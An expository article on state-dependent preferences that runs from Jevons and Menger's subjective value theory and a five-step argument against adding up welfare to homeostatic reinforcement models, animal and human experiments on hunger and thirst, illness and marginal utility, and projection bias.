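# State-dependent preferences: why a person's ranking of goods changes with circumstances, and what follows for welfare and common goals

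## The argument from thirst and hunger

A state-dependent preference is a preference between two goods that changes with the condition of the person choosing, or with how the world turns out. Suppose Ana comes in from a long walk in the sun and is offered either a glass of water or a piece of bread. She takes the water. The next day, when she has had plenty to drink but has missed two meals, she gets the same offer and takes the bread. The water and the bread are the same on both days, and neither choice is a mistake. Her personal state, meaning the condition she is in when she chooses, has changed. Thirst, hunger, illness and fear are all personal states.

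Ana's behaviour is ordinary, but it matters to economists and philosophers because much of economics describes a person by a single ranking of goods, and much of welfare theory concerns how to combine such rankings across a population. Some people conclude from cases like hers that both projects fail: Ana has no settled ranking, nobody can add up the welfare of millions of people like her, and "the common good" names nothing definite to aim at. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related case against central planning.

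### Rankings and the numbers attached to them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as subjective, meaning that it belongs to somebody, and comparative, meaning that it evaluates one thing against another. "Ana prefers water to bread" states a preference, but "Ana likes water" does not because it makes no comparison. A preference ordering, or ranking, lists a person's options from most to least preferred, with ties allowed. Economists usually assume that rankings are complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if Ana ranks water at least as high as bread, and bread at least as high as a blanket, she also ranks water at least as high as the blanket.

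Real people's preferences are sometimes incomplete or intransitive. Someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, so their ranking is incomplete. Transitivity fails in a well-known example with a thousand cups of coffee, each holding one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. Ana's problem is different, because her rankings on the thirsty day and the hungry day can each be complete and transitive and still differ from each other.

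A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Here are two utility functions for Ana when she is thirsty:

- water 3, bread 2, blanket 1
- water 90, bread 2, blanket 1

The two lines are equivalent as ordinal utility, where only the order of the numbers matters and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. They conflict if read as cardinal utility, where the sizes of the differences also matter. In the upper line, the step from bread to water equals the step from blanket to bread, but in the lower line it is 88 times as large. One can still multiply all the numbers in a cardinal function by the same positive amount and add a constant without changing what they represent. This could turn 3, 2, 1 into 16, 14, 12, much as one converts Celsius into Fahrenheit.

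The mathematician Henri Poincaré stated the ordinal view in a 1901 letter to the economist Léon Walras, which Walras printed as an appendix to *Économique et Mécanique* (1909). Poincaré wrote that he could call one satisfaction greater than another, because he preferred it, but that calling it two or three times greater meant nothing without an arbitrary convention. He compared satisfaction to temperature before thermodynamics, when physicists measured temperature by the expansion of mercury. They could just as legitimately have used another substance and got a different scale, provided that hotter things still came out higher.

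Most nineteenth-century economists assumed that people seek pleasure and that pleasure comes in amounts. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure those amounts accurately, and in 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued for dropping cardinal utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought cardinal numbers back in 1944, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these differed from the old quantities of pleasure. The new numbers were built to represent a person's preferences.

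To represent Ana on both days, a utility function needs a second slot for the state. Write u(x, s) for the utility of good x in state s. Then

u(water, thirsty) > u(bread, thirsty)

u(bread, hungry) > u(water, hungry).

Economists call such a function state-dependent utility. Each line compares two goods within one state. Neither line compares water when thirsty with bread when hungry, and we cannot infer that comparison from Ana's two choices at the table.

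### How value came to depend on the person

The idea that water has no fixed worth apart from somebody's need for it is the core of the subjective theory of value. Many earlier economists had traced a good's value to the labour needed to make it. Hermann Heinrich Gossen set out much of the subjective theory in a German book of 1854 that hardly anyone read. William Stanley Jevons in England, Carl Menger in Austria and Léon Walras in Switzerland arrived at it separately in the early 1870s.

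Jevons argues in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) that the utility of things arises from their relation to what people require and is "no inherent quality" of the things themselves. A person's own inclination "for the time" determines what is useful to them. His examples are also Ana's two goods, water and bread. A quart of water a day saves a person from a dreadful death, several more gallons are handy for cooking and washing, and past some point extra water is worthless or a nuisance. A first pound of bread a day prevents starvation, a second gives comparative plenty, and a third is almost superfluous.

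Jevons expressed this in calculus. If u is the total utility a person gets from a quantity x of some good, then the derivative du/dx is the "degree of utility" at that quantity, roughly the utility of a little more. Economists now call it marginal utility, and the law of diminishing marginal utility is the rule that it eventually falls as x grows. The law explains why water is nearly free even though it is indispensable. Its total utility is enormous, but people usually have so much of it that the last bucket adds almost nothing. In a drought they have less, so the last bucket adds more.

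Menger reached a similar result without calculus in *Principles of Economics* (1871), which defines value as the importance people attach to a good because they know that satisfying some need depends on having it. The people of an oasis whose spring gives more than enough water attach no value to a particular pail of it. If an earthquake cuts the flow, or if caravans arrive and drink from the same spring, each pail becomes valuable, and it loses that value once water is abundant again. Menger thought that once a need exists, the value of the good that meets it follows from what the person knows rather than from whim, and that people can get it wrong.

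Menger's account of choice between goods is close to Ana's case. He imagines a man for whom the importance of eating starts at 10, since his life depends on it, and falls to 0 as he fills up, while the importance of tobacco starts at 6. At first the man wants only food. Once he has eaten enough that more food rates a 6, he values a first smoke equally, and after that he prefers it to another helping. *Menger, Jevons and Walras De-Homogenized* (Jaffé, 1976) reports that several commentators see these stepwise scales as the beginnings of ordinal utility. Jevons, by contrast, started from Jeremy Bentham's project of calculating pleasures and pains, and he took utility to be an addition to a person's happiness.

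Walras, who was mainly interested in prices, used the word *rareté* for marginal utility, the intensity of the last want that a person's stock of a good satisfies. He conceded that no instrument measures this intensity from outside and that each person's appraisal of it stays private. He thought the theory of exchange still worked, because each trader makes the comparison inwardly. If bread costs twice as much as water, everyone who buys both stops buying when the last bit of bread is worth twice as much to them as the last bit of water. Ana and her neighbour end up with the same ratio, without anyone comparing Ana's thirst with her neighbour's.

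### Four things that are easy to confuse

Ana's reversal resembles several other familiar facts about wants, one of which is that tastes differ between people. Her brother Ben, just as thirsty and hungry as she is, might take the bread where she takes the water. Menger observed that one person often values highly what another disdains. T. E. Banfield, a Cambridge lecturer of the 1840s whom Jevons quotes at length, wrote that privations affect people differently according to their circumstances, and immediately added that some people cannot bear the loss of enjoyments that others never miss. Only the first remark could describe one person on two different days, since the second compares different people.

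The falling value of each further unit is the likeliest source of confusion, because textbooks so often explain it with thirst. Econlib's biography of Jevons does so: the first glass of water is a great relief to a thirsty person, and the second and third appeal less and less. But drinking does two things at once in this example. It adds to the amount Ana has drunk, and it takes away her thirst. Some invented numbers help to pull these apart. Suppose a piece of bread is worth 5 to Ana throughout, and successive glasses of water are worth the following:

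| Ana's state at the start | First glass | Second glass | Third glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a walk in the sun | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| After a morning indoors | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The values fall along each row because of diminishing marginal utility. They differ between the rows because her state differs, and this difference appears with the first glass, before she has drunk anything. After the walk she would choose two glasses of water ahead of the bread, while after the morning indoors she would choose the bread ahead of any water. A single fixed function of quantity can describe either row, but not both.

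Jevons's curves do not separate the hours when a person is hungry from the hours when he is full, because Jevons measured consumption by the day. He divided the food a person eats on average in twenty-four hours into ten parts and imagined removing them one at a time. Losing the first part hardly matters, losing the third does real harm, and further losses lead towards starvation. This approach suited a theory of what households buy, but it is less useful for predicting what Ana will choose at noon. Jevons did consider timing in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange*, where he remarked that a cup of water in the desert may save a life, and that things are useful only in moderate quantities and "at the right time". Menger made the distinction more explicitly, listing changes in people's needs and changes in the quantities available to them as separate reasons why a good's value changes.

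A lasting change of taste differs from a passing state such as thirst. If Ana comes home from a year abroad preferring rice to bread, eating lunch will not restore her old preference. When she is thirsty, her choices return to what they were once she drinks. Some cases are hard to classify, since a chronic illness is a state that may never pass, but the thirst and hunger in the argument below come and go within hours.

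### The five steps

Léon Walras's father, Auguste, ran into the difficulty a generation before his son's theory. He was also an economist, and he wanted to define the scarcity of a good as the gap between the quantity available and the sum of everyone's wants for it. Jaffé recounts that he came to see that this would not work. The wants of a multitude of people with different tastes, conditions and means did not, even in principle, add up to a quantity. The argument from thirst and hunger reaches a similar conclusion by way of changing states:

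1. A person's ranking of goods changes with their state. Ana ranks water above bread when thirsty and bread above water when hungry.
2. At any moment different people are in different states, and outsiders see those states poorly.
3. So no single ranking of goods describes a person, still less a population.
4. Adding up people's welfare requires such rankings, expressed on a common scale.
5. So nobody can add up the welfare of millions of people, and "the common good" fixes no objective.

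Steps 1 and 2 are claims of fact. Experiments can show whether thirst and hunger reorder people's choices, and by how much. Step 2 makes two separate claims, one about how states vary across a population and one about how much of that variation an observer can detect.

Step 3 is an inference from the earlier steps. It assumes that Ana ranks goods such as water and bread. Some theorists reply that "water when thirsty" and "water when not thirsty" are separate options, each with a fixed place in one longer list.

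Step 4 is a premise about what addition requires. It does not follow from the earlier steps, and it would need a defence even if nobody's state ever changed. Suppose Ana is thirsty, Ben is hungry, and a relief van can bring both of them water or both of them bread. Ana's utility is 3 for water and 1 for bread, and Ben's is 1 for water and 2 for bread, so water has the higher total, 4 to 3. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten changes neither his ranking nor the relative size of his differences, but bread then has the higher total, 21 to 13. Measuring each person's utility on a separate cardinal scale therefore does not settle the total, which also depends on how a unit of Ana's utility compares with a unit of Ben's. Philosophers and economists call this an interpersonal comparison. In the letter that Walras printed, Poincaré accepted that one can say whether the same individual gets more satisfaction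 in one circumstance than in another, but said that he had no means of comparing the satisfactions of two different individuals.

Step 5 is another inference, with two conclusions. The first is that the sum of individual welfare does not exist, or that nobody can find it. The second is that a society has no common objective, meaning no single ranking or target by which to direct all its resources. The second follows from the first only if a common objective must be a sum of individual welfare, and none of the five steps states this assumption.

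## How the body turns need into value

Thirst and hunger reorder Ana's wants because her body works to keep its water, energy, salt and warmth near certain levels, a process physiologists call homeostasis. The further she falls below one of these levels, the more she values a good that restores it. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, the dominant theory of motivation in psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, explained the appeal of rewards by the shortfalls they relieve. Critics then pointed to behaviour it could not explain, such as animals eating and drinking before they are short of anything. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt the idea as a mathematical model in which one fixed function produces Ana's rankings on both the thirsty day and the hungry day.

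### From a deficit to a reward

The model describes the body's condition as a point H, with one coordinate for each quantity that the body regulates. Two coordinates are enough for Ana: her water level h₁ and her energy level h₂. Another point, H*, marks the levels that her body defends. The drive D(H) measures how far H lies from H*:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Drive is the m-th root of the sum of the deficits, after each deficit is raised to the power n. The free parameters n and m control how steeply drive rises as a deficit grows.

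Eating or drinking moves the point. If an outcome K adds water or energy, the body goes from H to H + K, and the reward is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that pushes the body further from H* has a negative reward.

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and measure deficits in units such that one glass of water or one piece of bread makes up a deficit of 1. Ana comes in from her walk with a water deficit of 3 and a food deficit of 1. Her drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = √82, or about 9.06. A glass of water would cut it to √(2⁴ + 1⁴) = √17, about 4.12, so the glass is worth about 4.93. A piece of bread would cut it only to √(3⁴) = 9, so the bread is worth about 0.06. The same calculation for other states gives:

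| Water deficit | Food deficit | Value of a glass of water | Value of a piece of bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.93 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 4.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.41 | 1.00 |

Swapping the deficits swaps the values, although D is the same function in every row. In the notation for state-dependent utility, u(x, s) = D(s) − D(s + x), where the state s is the point H. The formula does not determine whether such a function gives Ana one settled ranking in a sense that matters for rationality.

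If the exponents n and m were both 1, the drive would be the sum of the deficits. A glass of water and a piece of bread would then each be worth 1 as long as Ana was both thirsty and hungry, and changing the size of either deficit would not make her prefer one to the other. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1, which reproduces several patterns seen in animals. Larger portions are worth more, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and each further unit adds less value. A strong need also lowers the value of goods that serve other needs. In the table, when Ana is slightly hungry, she values bread at 1.00 if she is not thirsty and at 0.06 if she is very thirsty.

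Successive glasses after the walk are worth 4.93, 2.71 and 0.41, and a fourth would be worth −0.41 because it would take her past the defended level. The value falls because each glass changes her state, and the number she has drunk has no separate effect in this model.

### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks rewards will not let its body drift into danger if it discounts the future, meaning that a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its full value, with γ between 0 and 1. Among all the sequences of outcomes that lead from the starting state to H*, the one with the largest discounted sum of rewards also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations from H*.

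The proof is short. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The bracketed term on the right is the discounted deviation. Since D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, a larger reward means a smaller discounted deviation.

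Suppose Ana will have three glasses of water and one piece of bread, and γ is 0.9. Drinking first gives her a discounted reward of 8.43 and a discounted deviation of 6.21. If she eats first, the reward falls to 7.71 and the deviation rises to 13.41. Without discounting, both orders would give her a reward of 9.06, because the total would depend only on her starting and final states, and she would have no reason to deal with the dangerous deficit first. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount.

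The theorem follows by algebra from the definition of reward, so it doesn't show that real animals compute anything like it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so the rats had learned to warm themselves in advance. Hull's theory of immediate drive reduction cannot explain this, because warming a body that is already at the right temperature temporarily increases its deviation. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response because it reduced their total deviation over the following day.

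### Taste as a forecast

A drink takes effect only after the animal has swallowed it, so the model needs some way to value water at the first sip. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate how an outcome will affect their bodies, and that this estimate determines the reward. They draw on an experiment by McFarland, who taught thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then made that key useless and added a yellow one. The animals that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon took to pecking it, but those that got the same amount through a tube to the stomach never did. Yet both routes satisfied thirst equally well, since the animals stopped drinking after the same total amount.

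An estimate based on taste can be wrong. Lithium chloride tastes like ordinary salt (sodium chloride) to rats, and rats that are short of sodium drink the two equally readily but largely refuse potassium chloride. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted the drive model to rats' choices between sodium and potassium. Their simulated rats then treated sodium and lithium alike, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers had given both salts the same initial taste estimate. The simulation also reproduced how dopamine responses to sodium grow with deprivation and shrink with satiety, which is stronger evidence because the researchers had fitted the model only to behaviour.

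### Hungry mice and thirsty mice

Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in bursts when an animal meets a cue that predicts a reward, and many neuroscientists think these bursts drive learning and motivation. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, measured these bursts in mice that worked for both food and water. One tone meant that a mouse could get a food pellet by poking its nose into one port within five seconds, and a different tone meant that it could get a few drops of water at another port. The same eleven mice did the task after a night without food and after a night without water. The table gives the dopamine neurons' peak responses to each tone, in standard deviations.

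| State | Food trials completed | Water trials completed | Dopamine response to food tone | Dopamine response to water tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 68% | 29% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Thirsty | 28% | 70% | 4.4 | 8.4 |

The reversal is large and nearly symmetrical, but the mice still completed more than a quarter of the trials for the good they did not lack. Each trial offered only one reward, so the percentages measure how readily the mice worked for food and for water, not which they would choose if offered both.

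Mamaligas and colleagues found that 72% of the individual neurons they recorded in hungry mice, and 62% in thirsty mice, responded to both tones. This fits the model's assumption that food and water contribute to a single reward number, though earlier work found that dopamine responses after swallowing involve largely separate cells for food and for water.

The researchers then made well-fed mice hungry by using a drug to activate the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, which normally become active when an animal lacks food. Five mice went from completing 22% of food trials to 65%. The average response of a dopamine neuron to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. These mice had no shortage of energy, so their wants followed the brain's signal of need rather than the body's reserves. In the drive model, H therefore has to mean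 the condition that the brain registers.

The evidence is more mixed for the model's claim that one need suppresses the value of other goods. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, put a receptive female into the cages of male mice that had eaten freely or had fasted for 18 or 48 hours. With food in the cage, the hungrier males spent less time mating. Without food, they mated for about as long as the well-fed males. The model's formula for reward has no term for the alternatives available, so hunger should lower the value of mating whether or not there is food nearby. Mating could have lost value in both conditions but still been the best option without food. Even so, time spent mating does not measure its value independently of the alternatives.

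### When both needs are equally strong

After two glasses of water, Ana in the worked example has a deficit of 1 in both water and food, and another glass is worth exactly as much to her as the bread. Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, standing midway between food and drink, would stay stuck there. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, now known as Buridan's ass. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a version of this problem, using mice that were both hungry and thirsty. Each mouse had two spouts within equal reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. When a certain odour signalled that both were available, the mouse got whichever it licked first. Each session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough.

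The mice took food many times in a row, switched suddenly to water, took water many times in a row, and switched back. They did not get stuck, satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, alternate to keep the two needs level, or choose at random. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. That implies runs of more than ten choices on average, whereas coin tosses would give runs of two.

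Mice still chose water more often the thirstier they were relative to their hunger. But a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. This comparison calls for some caution because Richman and colleagues did not measure thirst or hunger directly. They estimated each need from how much more water or food the mouse went on to take before it stopped, and errors in those estimates could make needs look less predictive than they are.

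They also stimulated thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Some bursts made a mouse switch from food to water and others had no visible effect, even in the same animal under the same conditions. Activity across the brain differed between runs of food choices and runs of water choices, and the researchers could predict a mouse's choice from activity in the second before the odour arrived. They explain this by picturing a ball jittering on a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger and thirst deepen the hollows, random noise moves the ball, and the mouse chooses according to where the ball is when the offer comes.

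This makes it harder to infer a ranking from a choice. When a mouse's needs for food and water are balanced, taking food mostly shows that it is in a run of food choices, not that it ranks food above water. A few minutes later it may take water, even though its needs haven't changed. Longer gaps between choices made switches more likely. A record of many choices is more informative because the share of water choices tracks relative thirst, but an observer who treats successive choices as independent will overestimate how much they reveal. The drive model can assign the values in the table but can't account for this pattern unless it includes a rule that makes each choice depend on the last.

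### The same stimulus, pleasant and unpleasant

The same stimulus can please or displease a person depending on their internal state. The physiologist Michel Cabanac named this alliesthesia, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation". In *Sensory pleasure*, Cabanac (1979) argued that pleasure signals that a stimulus is useful to the body and displeasure that it is dangerous.

Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017), in *From Thirst to Satiety*, tracked how pleasant thirsty people found water, sip by sip. Twenty-four volunteers went seven hours without drinking, then lay in a brain scanner and drank half a litre of water through a tube in fifty sips. They rated each sip from 1 (not pleasant) to 7 (very pleasant). The average rating fell from 5.8 over the first ten sips to 3.0 over the last ten, while their thirst fell from 5.5 to 2.3 on a similar scale. Their hunger stayed at 3.5, which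 suggests they were not simply lowering all their ratings as they tired of the task. But they rated thirst and pleasantness seconds apart, so some may have let one answer influence the other.

According to *Pleasures of the brain*, rats normally gape in disgust at a solution saltier than seawater, but after losing sodium they respond to it with the tongue movements they make for pleasant tastes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports a matching change in dopamine neurons. A salty taste pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level in normal rats, but in sodium-depleted rats it produced peaks larger than those for sugar.

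This change in value does not require practice. Laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, so researchers can create the need for the first time in an animal's life. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes how a cue that rats have learned to associate with an unpleasantly salty taste becomes attractive as soon as they need sodium. The rats behaved as if they remembered what the cue predicted and worked out its value from their current state. If they had stored a fixed value for each cue, they would have had to relearn it in the new state. The drive model can reproduce this behavior if the simulated animal stores expected outcomes instead of fixed values.

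Sometimes the level the body defends changes while the body's state stays the same. A healthy person defends a core temperature of about 37°C, so at 37.5°C a warm touch is unpleasant. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* (2014) gives the example of a fever that raises the defended level to 38°C. A core temperature of 37.5°C is then too low, and the same warm touch feels pleasant. In the model's terms, H* has changed while H and K have not. Keramati and Gutkin keep H* fixed but suggest that letting it shift with experience might explain drug tolerance and obesity.

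### Wanting without liking

Cabanac later proposed, in *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), that animals and people trade off warmth, food, water and other needs by maximising pleasure. Pleasure would then put unlike goods on one scale, as drive reduction does in Keramati and Gutkin's model. This requires that people want things to the extent that they enjoy them, but there is strong evidence that people can want something more or less than they enjoy it.

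*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews three decades of research on dopamine's role in wanting and enjoying rewards. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system in other rats, the rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Drugs that suppress dopamine make people want a reward less without making them enjoy it less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting one.

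People can even want something without noticing that they do. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons gave them a placebo and that they had tried each about equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Bodily state affects how strongly people are drawn to cues for a reward, as well as to the reward itself. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with proposing that hunger makes anything that signals food more attractive. The smell of a bakery would then draw Ana in if she had missed lunch, but not if she had just eaten.

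Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the separation between wanting and liking only "apparent". In this view, genes or learning specify certain things as rewards, and the same specification makes an animal work for them and feel good on getting them, which is an efficient design for evolution to produce. This explains why wanting and liking usually go together. It explains the dopamine-depleted rats less well, because one response can remain when the system behind the other fails, even if both have the same origin.

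The drive model uses one number for reward, so it cannot represent a good that a person strongly wants but barely enjoys. Economists mostly observe choices, which follow wanting more closely than enjoyment. If Ana's wants and enjoyments diverge, she has one ranking of what she will work for and another of what will please her, and both can change with her state.

### Goods with no level to defend

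Even for food, drive reduction does not explain everything people want. People often eat cake when they are full, which the basic model predicts they will not do. Keramati and Gutkin account for very tasty food by adding a bonus T to its reward, whatever the eater's state. If n = 4 and m = 2 again and Ana has no deficits, another piece of plain bread has a reward of −1, so she declines it. A slice of cake with the same energy and a bonus of 2 has a reward of +1, so she eats it. A second slice has a reward of −1, so she stops one unit above the level her body defends. This matches the observation that animals overeat when they have access to very tasty food, but the model does not derive the bonus from any need. A modeller has to set T from what the animal eats.

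The model also doesn't explain rewards that the body doesn't keep at a set level. Keramati and Gutkin give company and novelty as examples and call extending the model to them a key challenge. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) promotes the framework as a foundation for understanding motivation and decision-making generally, but the agents it describes still act to optimise their internal states. Ana's water, bread and blanket fit this description well enough, since her body regulates its water, energy and temperature. But her ranking also includes goods that don't fit it, such as a concert ticket or an evening with Ben.

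## How states change people's choices and predictions

Researchers can keep a mouse from water overnight, but experiments on people must use gentler methods, such as a missed meal, a salty snack or a gym session. Even the mild states these produce change what people choose, what they expect to want later and what they think other people want.

### Four hours without food or drink

Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, tested 55 people twice, once after four hours without food or drink and once after a full lunch and a drink. In each session the participants made 750 quick choices. Most were between a small sure reward and a lottery for more of the same thing, such as $2 or a chance of $50, or 60 ml of water or a chance of a litre. The rest were between a sure 50 cents and a lottery for food or water. The researchers then picked one trial of each type at random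 and gave the participants its outcome. The participants had to stay in the laboratory for another two hours with nothing to eat or drink except what they had won.

Deprivation made people slightly more willing to gamble. They chose the lottery 49% of the time when deprived and 45% of the time when full, and the change was similar for food, water and money, though less certain for money. People who seldom gambled when full gambled more when deprived, while those who gambled most when full gambled less. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because people who choose the lottery unusually often in one session tend to be nearer the average in the other. But chance would not make the whole group more alike, and judging from the standard errors, lottery rates varied about a fifth less when people were deprived.

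The researchers also estimated what food was worth to the participants relative to money. Their estimate rose from 0.20 when people were full to 0.26 when they were deprived, a change on the border of statistical significance. The estimate for water did not change, but Levy and colleagues point out that a real rise in water's value could have shown up instead in the number that describes how utility grows with the amount of water. Both goods do seem to have gained value by a simple count of the people who took every lottery over the 50 cents, however small the prize or poor the odds. Their share rose from 4% to 14% for food and from 7% to 14% for water.

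This experiment could not have detected a reversal like Ana's, because its participants were hungry and thirsty at the same time and no trial offered a choice between food and water.

### The value of money to a sick person

Illness can last much longer than thirst. Economists study how it changes the marginal utility of spending, or roughly what one more dollar is worth to a person, because this matters for insurance and retirement saving. Illness could lower or raise that value, since someone with bad knees gets less out of a walking holiday but more out of a taxi.

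In *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status* (1990), W. Kip Viscusi and William Evans used a survey in which chemical workers saw a warning label for a hazardous substance and stated how much extra pay they would want for working with it. Viscusi and Evans used the answers to estimate the workers' utility with and without a job injury, and concluded that an injury makes additional income worth less.

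*What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (2013), by Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo, follows older Americans over time and uses their reported happiness as a stand-in for utility. If falling ill lowers the happiness of rich people more than that of poor people, extra money adds less to happiness in sickness than in health. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases is associated with a 10 to 25% fall in the marginal utility of consumption.

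An effect of this size would change how a person should save. Suppose utility grows with the logarithm of spending, so that the marginal utility of spending x dollars is 1/x in a healthy year, and illness cuts this by 20%, to 0.8/x. Someone with $90,000 to divide between one healthy year and one sick year does best by spending $50,000 in the healthy year and $40,000 in the sick one, because the last dollar then adds the same utility in both. If illness raised marginal utility by 20% instead, the person should spend about $49,000 in the sick year and about $41,000 in the healthy one.

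Some economists have found that illness raises the value of spending. Lee Lillard and Yoram Weiss (1997) inferred from the saving and spending of retired people that consumption is worth more in sickness than in health. John Ameriks and colleagues, in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (2020), asked older people how much money they would set aside for a time when they needed help with everyday activities, and how much for other uses. The answers implied that people put a high value on having money when they need care.

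These estimates disagree partly because they concern different health conditions. A person who can no longer wash or dress alone wants expensive help that a person with high blood pressure doesn't need. The estimates also depend on who pays for treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues studied people with health insurance, who spent their own money largely on ordinary consumption, which illness may well make less enjoyable. People who must buy their own care have an important new use for their money when they become ill.

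Each method also has its own weakness. Happiness scores are a fair guide only if sick and healthy people use the scale in the same way. Saving depends on what people expect to need as well as what they will need. Most of the chemical workers priced an injury they had never had, so using their answers assumes they could tell what it would be like.

### Predicting one's own wants

There is good evidence that people find this kind of prediction difficult. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their wants will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias. Suppose a person is now in state s′ and wants to predict how much they will value good x in state s. In the simplest version of the model, the prediction is a weighted average of the true future value and the present value:

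predicted u(x, s) = (1 − a) · u(x, s) + a · u(x, s′)

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person predicts their future wants perfectly, and at 1 they expect to want the same things they want now.

Suppose Ana comes home thirsty from a walk and packs one item for tomorrow's train journey, when she will be hungry but not thirsty. The numbers below are invented.

| | Value now (thirsty) | True value on the train (hungry) | Her prediction if a = 0.2 | Her prediction if a = 0.5 |
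|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 | 3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Bread | 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

When a is 0.2, Ana underestimates how much better the bread will be, but she still packs it. When a is 0.5, she packs the water and regrets it on the train. Her choice switches when a passes 5/13, or about 0.38, so a moderate bias can make her misjudge how much she will want something without changing what she picks.

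The formula adds a value from one state to a value from another, so the two must be on the same scale. Ana's choices alone do not determine that scale. If both numbers in the "thirsty" column were ten times as large, her prediction for water at a = 0.2 would be 22.4, against 10.4 for bread, and she would pack the water.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) ran the experiment that fits the model most closely. They asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. The options were apples and bananas, which the researchers classed as healthy, and crisps, coated nuts and chocolate bars, which they classed as unhealthy. Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times. Loewenstein and colleagues give the percentages who picked an unhealthy snack:

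| State when choosing | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

The workers anticipated part of the change. Fewer hungry workers wanted an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full, but 42% still did, compared with 26% of those who were already full. If we treat the 78% and the 26% as people's true wants when hungry and when full, the hungry workers' forecasts were off by 16 points out of a true difference of 52, or 31%. The full workers' forecasts for a hungry afternoon were off by 22 points, or 42%. These fractions correspond only loosely to a, because the formula is about utilities and the table is about shares of people.

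The 78% and 26% figures are also the closest result in these experiments to Ana's reversal. Most hungry workers ranked crisps or chocolate above fruit, and most full workers did the opposite. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 52% of the workers would have switched from one kind of snack to the other with their state, and the rest, up to 48%, would have chosen the same kind in both.

Setton, Fisher and Spreng (2019), in *Mind the gap*, measured a similar mistake in dollars. Twenty-five people went five hours without food and then bid between $0 and $3 for each of 90 snacks that they might eat after a second session some days later. The auction's rules made it best for them to bid what each snack was worth to them. Their bids averaged $1.43 when they imagined being hungry at the second session and $0.93 when they imagined being full. When they all returned for that session, just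 after a meal with dessert, their bids averaged $0.60.

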